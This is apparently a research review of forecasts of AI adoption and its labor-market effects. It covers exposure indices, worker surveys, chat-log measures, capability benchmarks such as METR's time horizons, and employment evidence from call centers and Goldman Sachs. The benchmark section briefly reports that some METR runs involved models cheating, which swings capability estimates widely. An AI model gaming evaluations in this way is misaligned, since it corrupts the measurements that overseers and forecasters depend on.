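| Occupation | Predicted to use AI | Actually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
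| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 21% | 49% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Clerical workers use AI much less than their exposure suggests. Bick and colleagues think this may be because many of them handle confidential records and follow fixed procedures, or have limited technology skills and little incentive to adopt it. AI use also differs from predictions for individual tasks. Only 8% of people who check documents for accuracy or compliance use AI to do it, compared with 50% of those who research laws and precedents, though the predicted rate for both was 28%.

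Workers who use AI more than predicted tend to have more freedom in how they do their jobs. Some of the gaps between predicted and actual use are probably due to chance, though, because the comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points. People who take paid online surveys may also be unusually comfortable with software, which could partly explain why 61% of construction equipment operators in the sample use generative AI. The clerical result is more convincing because the predictions are off in the same direction for so many similar jobs.

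European data also suggest that freedom at work matters. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when 12% of workers used AI of this kind at work. Use rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of the workforce to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Among exposed employees in the same occupation, use was more common for those who had a say in their organization's decisions, had a degree, or did more abstract work such as solving problems. Workplace size made no clear difference once Henseke took the other factors into account.

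Pay seems to explain only part of the gap between predicted and actual AI use. The adoption condition implies that AI is worth less where it saves lower-paid hours, and receptionists and tellers earn much less than chief executives. But laundry workers and chauffeurs, who are also badly paid, use AI more than predicted, and operations research analysts, who are well paid, use it far less (33% instead of 61%).

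The survey also can't show what happens when AI replaces a worker instead of helping one. If a clinic installs software that answers its phones, it may employ fewer receptionists, and those who remain may never use AI themselves. Low use among clerical workers is therefore weak evidence that their jobs are safe.

### Adding costs

Lindenlaub and colleagues tried to improve on exposure scores by testing their idea that adoption depends on comparative advantage. They used a 2024 survey of German employees, linked to information about the workers and their workplaces, and found only a weak relationship between well-known exposure measures and the AI use that workers reported. They then built an index based on comparative advantage. In simplified form, AI has the advantage at a task when

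AI's output per hour ÷ AI's cost per hour > worker's output per hour ÷ hourly wage

Of the four quantities, only wages are easy to observe. Lindenlaub and colleagues estimate workers' productivity relative to their pay, convert exposure scores into estimates of AI's productivity, and use data on which workers adopted AI to infer the cost of using it for each task.

Suppose a claims clerk earns €30 an hour and processes ten claims in that time, so each claim costs €3. If the exposure score implies that AI could process 20 claims an hour, AI is cheaper as long as it costs less than €60 an hour, including set-up and checking. A researcher can infer that the cost is usually below €60 if most people who do this task use AI, and probably higher if few do.

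The resulting index explains almost 60% of the variation in AI use across German occupations, compared with 14% for a model with exposure alone. The two approaches produce substantially different results for about 30% of workers.

### How much of the improvement comes from fitting

The 60% figure overstates how well the index would forecast, because the cost estimates already use information about adoption. In the extreme case, a researcher could infer a separate cost for each occupation from its AI use, giving higher costs to occupations that use AI less. The model would then explain 100% of the variation without predicting anything.

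Inferring costs by task limits this problem, because many occupations share the same tasks. If both paralegals and journalists summarize documents, one cost has to fit both. But adding enough variables raises R-squared even if they are useless. Suppose exposure explains 14% of the variation across 100 occupations. Adding 20 columns of random numbers to the regression would raise that to about 32% on average, and adding 50 would raise it to about 58%. This example doesn't measure how much of the German index's improvement is spurious, because the index isn't a regression on random numbers and economic theory restricts how it uses costs. But it does show that an increase from 14% to 60% is not strong evidence by itself.

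A better test would infer costs from some occupations and use them to predict adoption in others, much as Garg and colleagues left out one country at a time. A forecaster would also want to know how well costs inferred from the 2024 survey predict use in 2026, and how much the index explains with AI's cost held equal across tasks. The last calculation would isolate the contribution of workers' pay and productivity, the parts of the index closest to what industry accounts record.

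The low starting point also makes the improvement look large. In the US survey, Felten's score alone explains 53% of the variation. The two surveys differ in country, date and how they ask about AI, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the gain from adding costs might be much smaller where exposure already predicts well.

Another problem is that costs inferred this way can include anything that stops people from using AI. If a hospital forbids staff to put patient records into a chatbot, adoption will be low, and the model will assign a high cost to handling those records. Cutting the price of computing tenfold would not lower that cost. A forecaster who treated all of the inferred cost as the price of AI would expect hospitals to adopt it as prices fell, when they might be waiting for privacy rules to change.

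Henseke's data allow a rough check with a measure of labor costs that doesn't come from adoption. Countries with higher output per worker usually pay higher wages, so if wages mattered a great deal, exposure should predict AI use more strongly there. It does at first, but workers in those countries also use computers more. After accounting for that, Henseke finds almost no correlation (0.04) between output per worker in 2019 and how strongly exposure predicts AI use, compared with 0.49 for workplace training. The 35 countries in the data are too few to rule out an effect of wages. The survey also measures workers' own use of AI, and a worker who tries a free chatbot may not care how much the employer saves.

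Comparative advantage is still a sensible explanation of why exposed workers often don't use AI. The German result leaves it unclear how much adding costs would improve a forecast made before we know who adopts AI.

### Why larger groups are easier to predict

The same kind of exposure score can look nearly useless or very accurate, depending on whether it predicts the behavior of individuals, occupations or countries. The first four rows of the next table use Eloundou's full-credit score and the US survey. The last row comes from *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which uses exposure scores from the International Labour Organization.

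| What exposure predicts | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Whether a worker uses AI for a particular task | 3% |
| Whether a worker uses AI at work | 8% |
| Share of people using AI for each kind of task | 44% |
| Share of workers using AI in each occupation | 50% |
| Use of Claude per person in each country | 77% |

An exposure score gives every worker in an occupation the same number, so it can't explain why one accountant uses AI and another doesn't. Occupation accounts for only about 18% of the variation in AI use between individual workers. If exposure explains half of the variation between occupations and none of the variation within them, it should explain about 9% (0.5 × 18%) of the variation between workers, which is close to the 8% that Bick and colleagues found. Exposure explains a larger share of the variation between occupation averages because averaging removes most of the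 individual differences.

Those individual differences are large. Knowing which task a worker is doing explains 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it. Adding the worker's age, sex, race and education raises this to only 13%, while adding the worker's identity raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for much of what they do, while others doing the same tasks hardly use it. Bick and colleagues think experience is part of the reason. Among people who used AI for at least one task, those already using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than otherwise similar workers. Early users may just be keener, but the researchers also found that workers were more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks were ones people often use it for. If experience spreads use in this way, occupations that use AI less today could catch up without any change in their exposure or costs.

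Country averages can make exposure look important when something else is responsible. Murugan and colleagues calculated the average exposure of workers in 141 countries. It explained 77% of the variation in Claude use, 81% of the variation in countries' ranking by ChatGPT use, and 61% of the variation in Microsoft's estimates of generative AI adoption. But countries with high exposure also tend to be rich and to have many white-collar workers. Once the researchers included national income and the share of white-collar jobs, adding exposure explained at most another 0.1 percentage points of the variation.

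The size of the relationship also suggests that tasks aren't the only cause. National exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, and an increase of 0.10 goes with 12 times as much Claude use per person. A different mix of jobs seems unlikely to have such a large effect without better internet access and higher incomes.

Henseke's worker-level results show the same problem on a smaller scale. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure goes with an increase of 10.1 percentage points in the chance of using AI. This falls to 6.6 points after accounting for education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 points after adding employment status, workplace size and industry. About half of the apparent effect of exposure therefore reflects other differences between workers and workplaces.

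Industries combine many occupations, so exposure should usually predict an industry's average AI use better than an individual's. This may help explain why *From Potential to Practice* finds that AI use across German sectors closely follows exposure indices, although the fit across German occupations is weak. But the country results suggest that a simple count of office workers might predict AI use nearly as well as an elaborate index, and that a high R-squared across industries is little evidence of why they adopt AI.

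### What chat logs measure

Researchers can also rank occupations using records of what people ask chatbots to do, without estimating exposure or costs. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, used a language model to sort 200,000 anonymized conversations with Microsoft's Copilot into O\*NET work activities. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have sorted conversations with Claude and ChatGPT in similar ways. Linking these activities to the occupations that involve them gives a measure of AI use in each occupation.

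In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory use such records to measure what is often called observed exposure. Murugan and colleagues note that Massenkoff and McCrory found large gaps between theoretical exposure and actual use in several occupations. Observed exposure is therefore closer to a measure of adoption than a measure of what AI could do.

A task's share of chats depends on its adoption rate, but also on how many people do the task and how many chats each use takes. Suppose half of all workers edit documents and 20% of them use AI for it, while 2% of workers research case law and 50% of them use AI for it. If each use takes one chat, editing produces ten times as many chats, even though its adoption rate is less than half as high. Chat logs also contain no information about people who don't use AI.

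Bick and colleagues mainly object that classifiers often assign chats to the wrong task because they have no data on the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyze data for a research project, the matching O\*NET task is researching a topic in the professor's field. A classifier may instead label the chat as data analysis, which O\*NET lists for other occupations but not for economics professors, so the professor's use of AI counts toward those occupations.

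The objection fits the data well. About 15% of ChatGPT messages are for editing written materials, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. Many more people edit, but in O\*NET it is included in tasks such as preparing reports. The largest activity accounts for 17% of use in the Claude data and 23% in the Copilot data, compared with 4% in the survey. Differences between the companies' users probably explain some of this, since people may choose different chatbots for different work.

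Activities' shares of use in the survey correlate at only 0.10 to 0.34 with their shares in the three sets of chat logs. A few very large categories dominate these figures, so they overstate the disagreement in rankings. The rank correlations are 0.35 to 0.57, and the correlations among the chat logs are fairly high, at 0.62 to 0.69. The survey also has gaps, because it asks only about ten activities per occupation and workers may not notice AI built into other software.

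Chat logs are therefore useful for seeing which general activities people use AI for, such as writing and coding, but the survey is a better guide to which occupations have adopted it. Misassigned chats are also a reason to be wary of exposure scores adjusted to match chatbot use, including Mouchel and colleagues' Claude-weighted index.

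## Forecasts built on AI capability

Exposure scores help predict which occupations use AI, but they don't give dates. To predict when AI will be able to do an occupation's work, forecasters also need to know how fast AI is improving. They usually measure what current systems can do, extend the trend, work out which tasks the better systems could handle, and estimate the year when AI's work in an occupation or industry will meet some standard of quality.

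Suppose AI handles 60% of test insurance claims acceptably and improves by 10 percentage points a year. A forecaster who believes insurers need 90% would expect automation in three years. That forecast would be too early if real claims are harder than the test, if progress slows, or if insurers need 99%. If claims handling is only a fifth of insurers' payroll, the forecaster also still knows little about when the rest of the industry's work will be automated.

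### What the tests measure

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so that METR knows how long each one takes. METR then tests AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve for each agent:

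chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ T))

T is the time a person needs, and b is negative if longer tasks are harder for AI. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the AI can do, not how long the AI works on it.

METR (2026) found in its original data that the horizon, the length of task AI can finish, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the test in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

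A one-week horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a week of someone's job. METR compares AI with people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and most of its tasks have answers that a computer can check. AI does worse at work that requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

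Long horizons are also hard to measure. Before the November update, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. Estimates also depend on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

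Other researchers have tested a wider range of paid work. Mazeika (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced a test based on real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* updates that work. In the MIT study *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI's answers to tasks from their own occupations. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested expert work in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gives the full results of Epoch AI's November trial on its own work.

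| Test | Work tested | Standard | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | At least as good as a paid professional's work | Best model passes on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% in October 2025 |
| MIT study | 6,648 kinds of task that involve text | A manager would accept the answer without edits | Over 70% for tasks of about 1.5 hours in late 2025, up from 60% in mid-2024 |
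| GDPx | Expert tasks in 11 fields | The test's own scoring | Best model scores 12% |
| Epoch AI's trial | Tasks that Epoch's staff do | What Epoch expects of its employees | No model met the standard on any task |

The results differ so much partly because the tests involve different kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues gave the AI all the information it needed and asked for a written answer of no more than 700 words. The Remote Labor Index requires finished files, such as 3D models or animated advertisements. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total value of its projects at more than $140,000, or nearly $600 each.

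OpenAI's GDPval compares AI's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Its tasks, like those in the Remote Labor Index, are well defined and fairly self-contained, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Even a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job, which limits its use in forecasting automation by industry. OpenAI also published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). The same model scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on a puzzle test depending on the software that connected it to the test, so some of the apparent capability comes from the set-up.

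Models with similar general scores can perform very differently on a particular set of tasks. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks in the first round of its trial. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Strengths also vary by field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering. A forecaster who applies one overall score to every industry will miss these differences.

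Grading is another source of error. The Center for AI Safety tried having an AI agent judge the freelance projects, after adjusting it to match human judgments of earlier models. The agent estimated that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 17.9% of projects, while human graders found 6.25%. Its ranking of the models was still close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Exposure scores have the same weakness, but it matters more in capability forecasts, because a predicted date depends on the actual success rate as well as the ranking.

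### Extending the trend

Forecasters can check extrapolations against later results. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that METR's 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. The long-run trend implied less than 20. By March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), and the November figure of about a working week is near the top of the predicted range. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but a forecast that extended the long-run trend would have been too low by about a factor of two within a year.

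The choice of trend matters more over longer periods. If the horizon is 40 hours now, it must double about 5.6 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That would happen in mid-2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if it doubles every seven months. METR (2026) cautions against speculating about horizons of months or years, because reasonable ways of adding longer tasks to the test could produce quite different trends.

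Errors in the level of the time horizon affect forecasts less than errors in its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in measuring how long people take on tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size in the horizon shifts a predicted date by about four months.

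Reliability requirements cause a longer delay. In Metavert's figures, the tasks at which recent models succeed 80% of the time are roughly a tenth to a quarter as long as those at which they succeed half the time. At the current pace, a firm that needs 80% reliability would wait about 7 to 12 months longer than one that needs only 50%. Many firms need much more than 80%, but METR says measuring the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length.

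Doubling the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Outside software, task length may be the wrong measure. Success falls more slowly with task length in the MIT data (b = −0.27) than in METR's (b = −1.08). An AI that succeeds at 60% of tasks of a given length would succeed at about 53% of tasks ten times as long by the MIT figure, and about 34% by METR's. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI improves at short and long tasks together instead of suddenly mastering one length after another. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall with task length at all.

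Measuring progress by task length also makes it look faster than it is when the curve is flat. Suppose AI's success rate rises from 60% to 62.4%. The length of task at which it succeeds 60% of the time becomes 2.4 times as long on the MIT curve, but only 24% longer on METR's. Mertens and colleagues calculate that task length doubles every 2.7 months in their data, but they prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rises by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

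The study projects that by 2030, AI will succeed at 88% to 97% of the tasks examined, at the minimum acceptable quality. It calls this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. But the data end in the third quarter of 2025, so the projection doesn't account for any speed-up since then.

### From tasks to industries

Even an accurate projection for individual tasks can rank occupations in the wrong order. The table shows some of the success rates Mertens and colleagues found.

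| Kind of occupation | Answers acceptable without edits |
|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% |
| Food preparation and serving | 64.8% |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% |
| Management | 56.0% |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% |
| Legal | 49.8% |

A forecaster who ranked occupations by these rates would expect AI to reach mechanics and builders before programmers and lawyers, which is almost the reverse of actual use. The study covers only tasks that have a substantial written part and on which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. AI may write a good repair estimate, but mechanics spend little of their day writing estimates. If the tasks covered take up 10% of a mechanic's time and 90% of a lawyer's, AI could do about 7% of the mechanic's work and 45% of the lawyer's.

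Forecasters usually score an industry by taking the employment-weighted average of its occupations' scores. When Sartor and colleagues do this for robots in 250 US industries, logging, mining, trucking and warehousing rank near the top. But the ranking includes no dates, because the calculation doesn't take into account when robots will be able to do the work.

Some industries have hardly any tests on which to base a forecast. Kan and colleagues left government, real estate and insurance out of GDPx because they expect AI companies to earn their first trillion dollars in a few fields where very capable AI is worth the most. They think a general benchmark shouldn't choose its fields by their share of the economy. Their approach is reasonable for tracking the best models, but someone forecasting automation in insurance would have to guess from results in finance and law.

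The last step, choosing the quality bar, can move the predicted date by years. Across all the models in the MIT study, 60% of answers were acceptable without edits, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. If the success rate for 1.5-hour tasks keeps following the same curve, it will reach 80% in early 2027, 90% in mid-2029, 95% in 2031 and 99% around 2036. A marketing firm might accept 80%, while a pharmacy might need 99%. The bar an industry needs depends on how serious mistakes are and who catches them, which the tests don't measure.

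Firms don't necessarily adopt AI once it is capable enough to do the work. Sartor and colleagues contrast the 50% figure with a finding that only 11% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 have integrated AI deeply. Cost also matters. In the Remote Labor Index, testers allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. It succeeded on 15.8% of projects, so each acceptable one could cost up to about $950, more than the average professional charged. A client who knew in advance which projects AI could do would pay far less.

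### Scoring occupations at four stages

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) is the most direct test of whether rising capability predicts AI use. It scores US occupations at four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering), and agents. It dates widespread workplace use of the last three to March 2023, January 2025 and January 2026.

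They first had a language model split O\*NET's 19,281 tasks into 99,157 smaller ones. For a tax preparer, for example, entering figures and explaining a return to the client became separate items. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then judged how much of the time on each item AI could save at each stage, whether AI could complete it without a person, and whether people would keep an advantage at it. The score for a whole task, from 0 to 100, is

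(time saved + share AI can complete + (100 − share where people keep an advantage)) ÷ 3

If AI could save 60% of the time on a task and complete 40% of it alone, and people kept an advantage at 30% of it, the task would score the average of 60, 40 and 70 (100 − 30), or about 57. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on tasks that more of its workers do.

These scores measure more than capability, so they already include some of what a combined model would add. For time saved and completion, the researchers used the models to produce two estimates, one for the technology alone and one that accounted for economic, legal and organizational constraints, and kept the more cautious one.

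The average occupation scored 12 before generative AI, 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. Computer programmers' score rose by 65 points over the four stages and dishwashers' by 9. Dominski and colleagues compared the scores with AI use in 141 occupations, using survey data from Bick and colleagues.

| Measure | Correlation with AI use | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Level before generative AI | −0.01 | 0.00 |
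| Level with chatbots | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Level with reasoning models | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Level with agents | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Change from before generative AI to agents | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Change from before generative AI to reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Change from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Eloundou's index, full credit | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Felten's index, 2023 version for language models | 0.70 | 0.48 |

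Changes in exposure scores predict AI use better than their levels because the levels include exposure to older technology, which has nothing to do with who uses generative AI. Suppose one occupation's score rises from 25 to 55 and another's from 5 to 45. The first ends with the higher score, but generative AI added 40 points to the second and 30 to the first. If workers adopt AI for what the new systems can do, the second occupation should use it more. Subtracting the early score also removes lasting differences in how the models rate different kinds of work.

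The advantage over Eloundou's index is small. With 141 occupations, each of the higher correlations has a margin of error of roughly 0.07, so 0.77 is not clearly better than 0.73. The 0.77 also comes from the best of seven versions of the score, and a forecaster could not have known beforehand which version that would be.

A bigger problem is that the language models rated all four stages in 2026, when many people had been using chatbots for years, so their training data may have included information about who used chatbots. Eloundou's ratings date from March 2023, so hindsight can't explain their success. A forecaster in 2023 also couldn't have measured what reasoning models would add. The chatbot score is the closest to what was known then, and it explains only 16% of the variation. The study therefore supports updating exposure scores as AI improves, but it doesn't show that the updated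 scores can predict adoption years ahead. A better test would compare the rise in an occupation's score with the later growth in its AI use.

### Fewer young workers in office jobs

Dominski and colleagues also studied employment using the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. They compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023, across occupations whose workers were similar in age, sex, race, education and region. They report results per standard deviation of the rise in exposure, or about 12 points. That is roughly the gap between the average office occupation and the average computing occupation.

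Total employment was 1.9% lower for each standard deviation, which could easily be due to chance. The number of workers under 30 was about 8% lower, and among those without a college degree it was about 10% lower. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than laying them off, because unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in these occupations. Meanwhile, the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 rose by about 4.5%.

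The decline was not largest in the occupations where AI improved most. Office and administrative jobs employ 13% of young workers but account for 42% of the estimate for that group. Customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter of the estimate. Computing and mathematical occupations account for 2%, even though their exposure rose by an average of 53 points, compared with 41 for office jobs. Their contribution may be small partly because the comparison adjusts for education, which is correlated with much of their rise in exposure. About two-fifths of the estimate comes from occupations such as nursing, where exposure rose less than average and the number of young workers held up or grew.

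Bick and colleagues found that 30% of customer service representatives use AI, compared with 79% of software developers. So jobs for young people shrank most in work where relatively few employees use AI themselves. One explanation is that companies let software answer customers directly, but the employment data can't confirm this because they don't record which employers use AI.

Several checks support a link with AI, though they don't prove it. In similar comparisons that ended before ChatGPT's release, young workers' employment hardly differed between more and less exposed occupations. Using Eloundou's or Felten's older scores gives a larger decline, 9% to 10%, so the result doesn't depend on hindsight in the new ratings. But the 8% figure relies on the first two quarters of 2026, and comparisons ending in 2025 give only 3% to 5%. Accounting for remote work in each occupation reduces the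 estimate to 4% to 6% in most versions, and some of these are not statistically significant.

A forecaster using Eloundou's index in 2023 could have predicted that exposed occupations would employ fewer young people, but probably not which of those occupations would lose the most. Capability scores would have pointed to programmers. To predict disruption, a forecaster also needs to know whether an employer can hand a whole piece of work to software and how much of that work new hires do.

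Industry rankings would not have shown most of this change. When Dominski and colleagues accounted for the industries that employed each occupation's workers, the decline among young workers shrank only from 8.2% to 6.6%. Most of the decline reflected differences between occupations within the same industries, such as between customer service staff and nurses at health care companies, and it barely affected total employment. An industry could lose many of its entry-level office jobs while its headcount and wage bill stayed about the same.

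## From adoption to lost jobs and lost profits

An industry can use AI heavily without losing jobs. Most early use helps employees instead of replacing them, and only about 4% of US firms told the Census Bureau that AI had changed their headcount. Lower costs can also bring in enough new customers to keep everyone employed. An industry that hardly uses AI can still lose jobs and profits when its customers adopt it. If banks answer customers' questions with software, the call center companies they used to hire lose the work. A shop owner who drafts a lease with a chatbot takes business from a law firm that may not use AI at all.

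To get from adoption to disruption, a forecaster has to predict how customers and competitors will react.

### The Hicks-Marshall rules

The British economists Alfred Marshall and John Hicks worked out how far employment falls when labor becomes more expensive. In the usual form of their result, a 1% rise in wages reduces employment by

(1 − s) × σ + s × η percent

where s is labor's share of costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of machines. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which sales fall when the product's price rises by 1%. The formula assumes that firms use only labor and machines, that competition keeps prices in line with costs, and that firms can buy as many machines as they want at the going price.

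A wage rise reduces employment more if machines can easily replace workers (a high elasticity of substitution, σ) or if customers are sensitive to prices (a high elasticity of demand, η). Hicks showed that the reduction is also larger where labor's share of costs is larger, but only if η is greater than σ, a condition Marshall had not included. For example, if σ is 0.5 and η is 2, a 1% wage rise cuts employment by 1.4% where labor's share is 60% and by 0.8% where it is 20%. If σ is 2 and η is 0.5, the cuts are 1.1% and 1.7%.

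AI lowers the price of machines instead of raising wages. With wages fixed, the same assumptions give

percentage change in employment = (1 − s) × (η − σ) × percentage fall in the price of machines

Firms replace some workers with cheaper machines, but they also cut their prices and sell more, which requires more workers. Employment rises if η is greater than σ.

Suppose labor's share of costs is 60% in both translation and tax preparation, σ is 1 in both, and the price of software and computing falls by 10%. Suppose also that η is 2.5 for translation, because online shops would translate many more pages if it cost less, and 0.3 for tax preparation, because few people would buy more tax returns at a lower price. These elasticities are invented for illustration.

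| | Translation | Tax preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and price | −4% | −4% |
| Labor per unit of output | −4% | −4% |
| Output | +10% | +1.2% |
| Employment | +6% | −2.8% |

The same cost saving raises employment in one industry and cuts it in the other, and no one could have predicted this difference from the two industries' accounts.

When AI takes over tasks that only people could do before, comparing hours with prices directly is simpler. For small changes, employment rises if η times the percentage fall in price exceeds the percentage fall in hours per unit of output. Suppose AI takes over 10% of the hours at a fifth of the wage cost, and firms pass the whole saving on to customers. If labor is 60% of costs, prices fall by 4.8%, and employment grows if η is above about 2.1. If labor is 15% of costs, prices fall by only 1.2%, and η would have to be above 8.3, which is implausible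 for almost any industry.

So for the same percentage of hours saved, jobs are more likely to survive in a labor-heavy industry, because its prices fall further. A forecaster who expects more job losses where the labor share is large may therefore be wrong. But this result depends on firms passing the saving on to customers. If they keep it, prices stay the same and employment falls by 10% in both industries.

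Exposure scores don't help with any of this. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) that its exposure measures leave out how demand responds when AI lowers prices.

### Goldman's tracker

In the December 2026 edition of its AI Adoption Tracker, Goldman Sachs reported that industries with higher AI adoption had weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, and called the relationship statistically significant, according to Lichtenberg. In March, the bank had described the correlation between AI adoption and broad labor market outcomes as small and insignificant (Fortune, 2026).

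This is some of the best evidence that industries that adopted AI early are also becoming the first to lose jobs, but it is still only a correlation. Computing and publishing firms lead in adoption, and technology companies had other reasons to hire less, including higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic. Goldman's economists see the clearest losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Several of these occupations exist in many industries, so an industry ranking would miss part of the effect.

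The tracker also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out jobs that companies stop filling. Goldman's model, which estimates the net effect, put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. The bank expects AI to displace 6% to 7% of workers, or roughly 11 million, over the long term. At 11,000 a month, that would take more than 80 years. Displaced workers often find other jobs, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the forecast assumes that losses will speed up greatly.

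Layoff announcements are a poor guide to whether job losses from AI are speeding up. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable over the summer, so the swing probably reflects a few large announcements and the reasons companies chose to give. Some companies may also be cutting staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. The firm's Andy Challenger said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

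Much of that money goes into data centers. Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to them have grown by 319,000 more since 2022 than the general trend in construction would imply. That estimate isn't comparable with the layoff count, which is a tally of announcements, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. Still, the estimate shows that AI can affect jobs far from the industries that use it, and a forecast based only on which industries could automate their own work would miss those effects.

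### Call centers

Job losses from AI seem most likely in customer service. Revelio Labs, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), reported that call center employment worldwide had grown for more than a decade before peaking in December 2023, and was now 5.3% below that peak. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots and started in rich countries.

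The Hicks-Marshall rules suggest why employment might fall here. People don't call their bank more often when each call costs the bank less, so η is low, and software can handle many calls without help, so σ is high. The adoption condition may also explain why the decline started in rich countries. AI costs about the same everywhere, so it becomes cheaper than highly paid workers first. But companies moving call centers abroad to save on wages would produce the same pattern.

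The Philippines, one of the main destinations for this work, has not followed the global trend. Its industry association says that contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). That figure includes office work other than answering calls, and an industry group has an interest in reporting growth. Both reports could still be right, because employment can fall worldwide and rise in the Philippines if companies automate some calls and move others from Ohio to Manila.

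In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the call center workers who left their jobs found other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. The effect on these workers would show up more in wage data than in employment figures.

Neither figure would be easy to predict from industry accounts. A bank's wage bill doesn't include the pay of workers who handle its outsourced calls. The call center company's wage bill does, but the company's customers can decide to automate that work without consulting it.

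### Job losses and growth inside firms

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) uses résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023 to study how AI changed the mix of jobs within firms. It infers what each firm used AI for from the résumés of employees who had built AI systems, then compares those uses with the tasks in each occupation. Unlike most indices, its index can therefore give the same occupation different scores at different firms.

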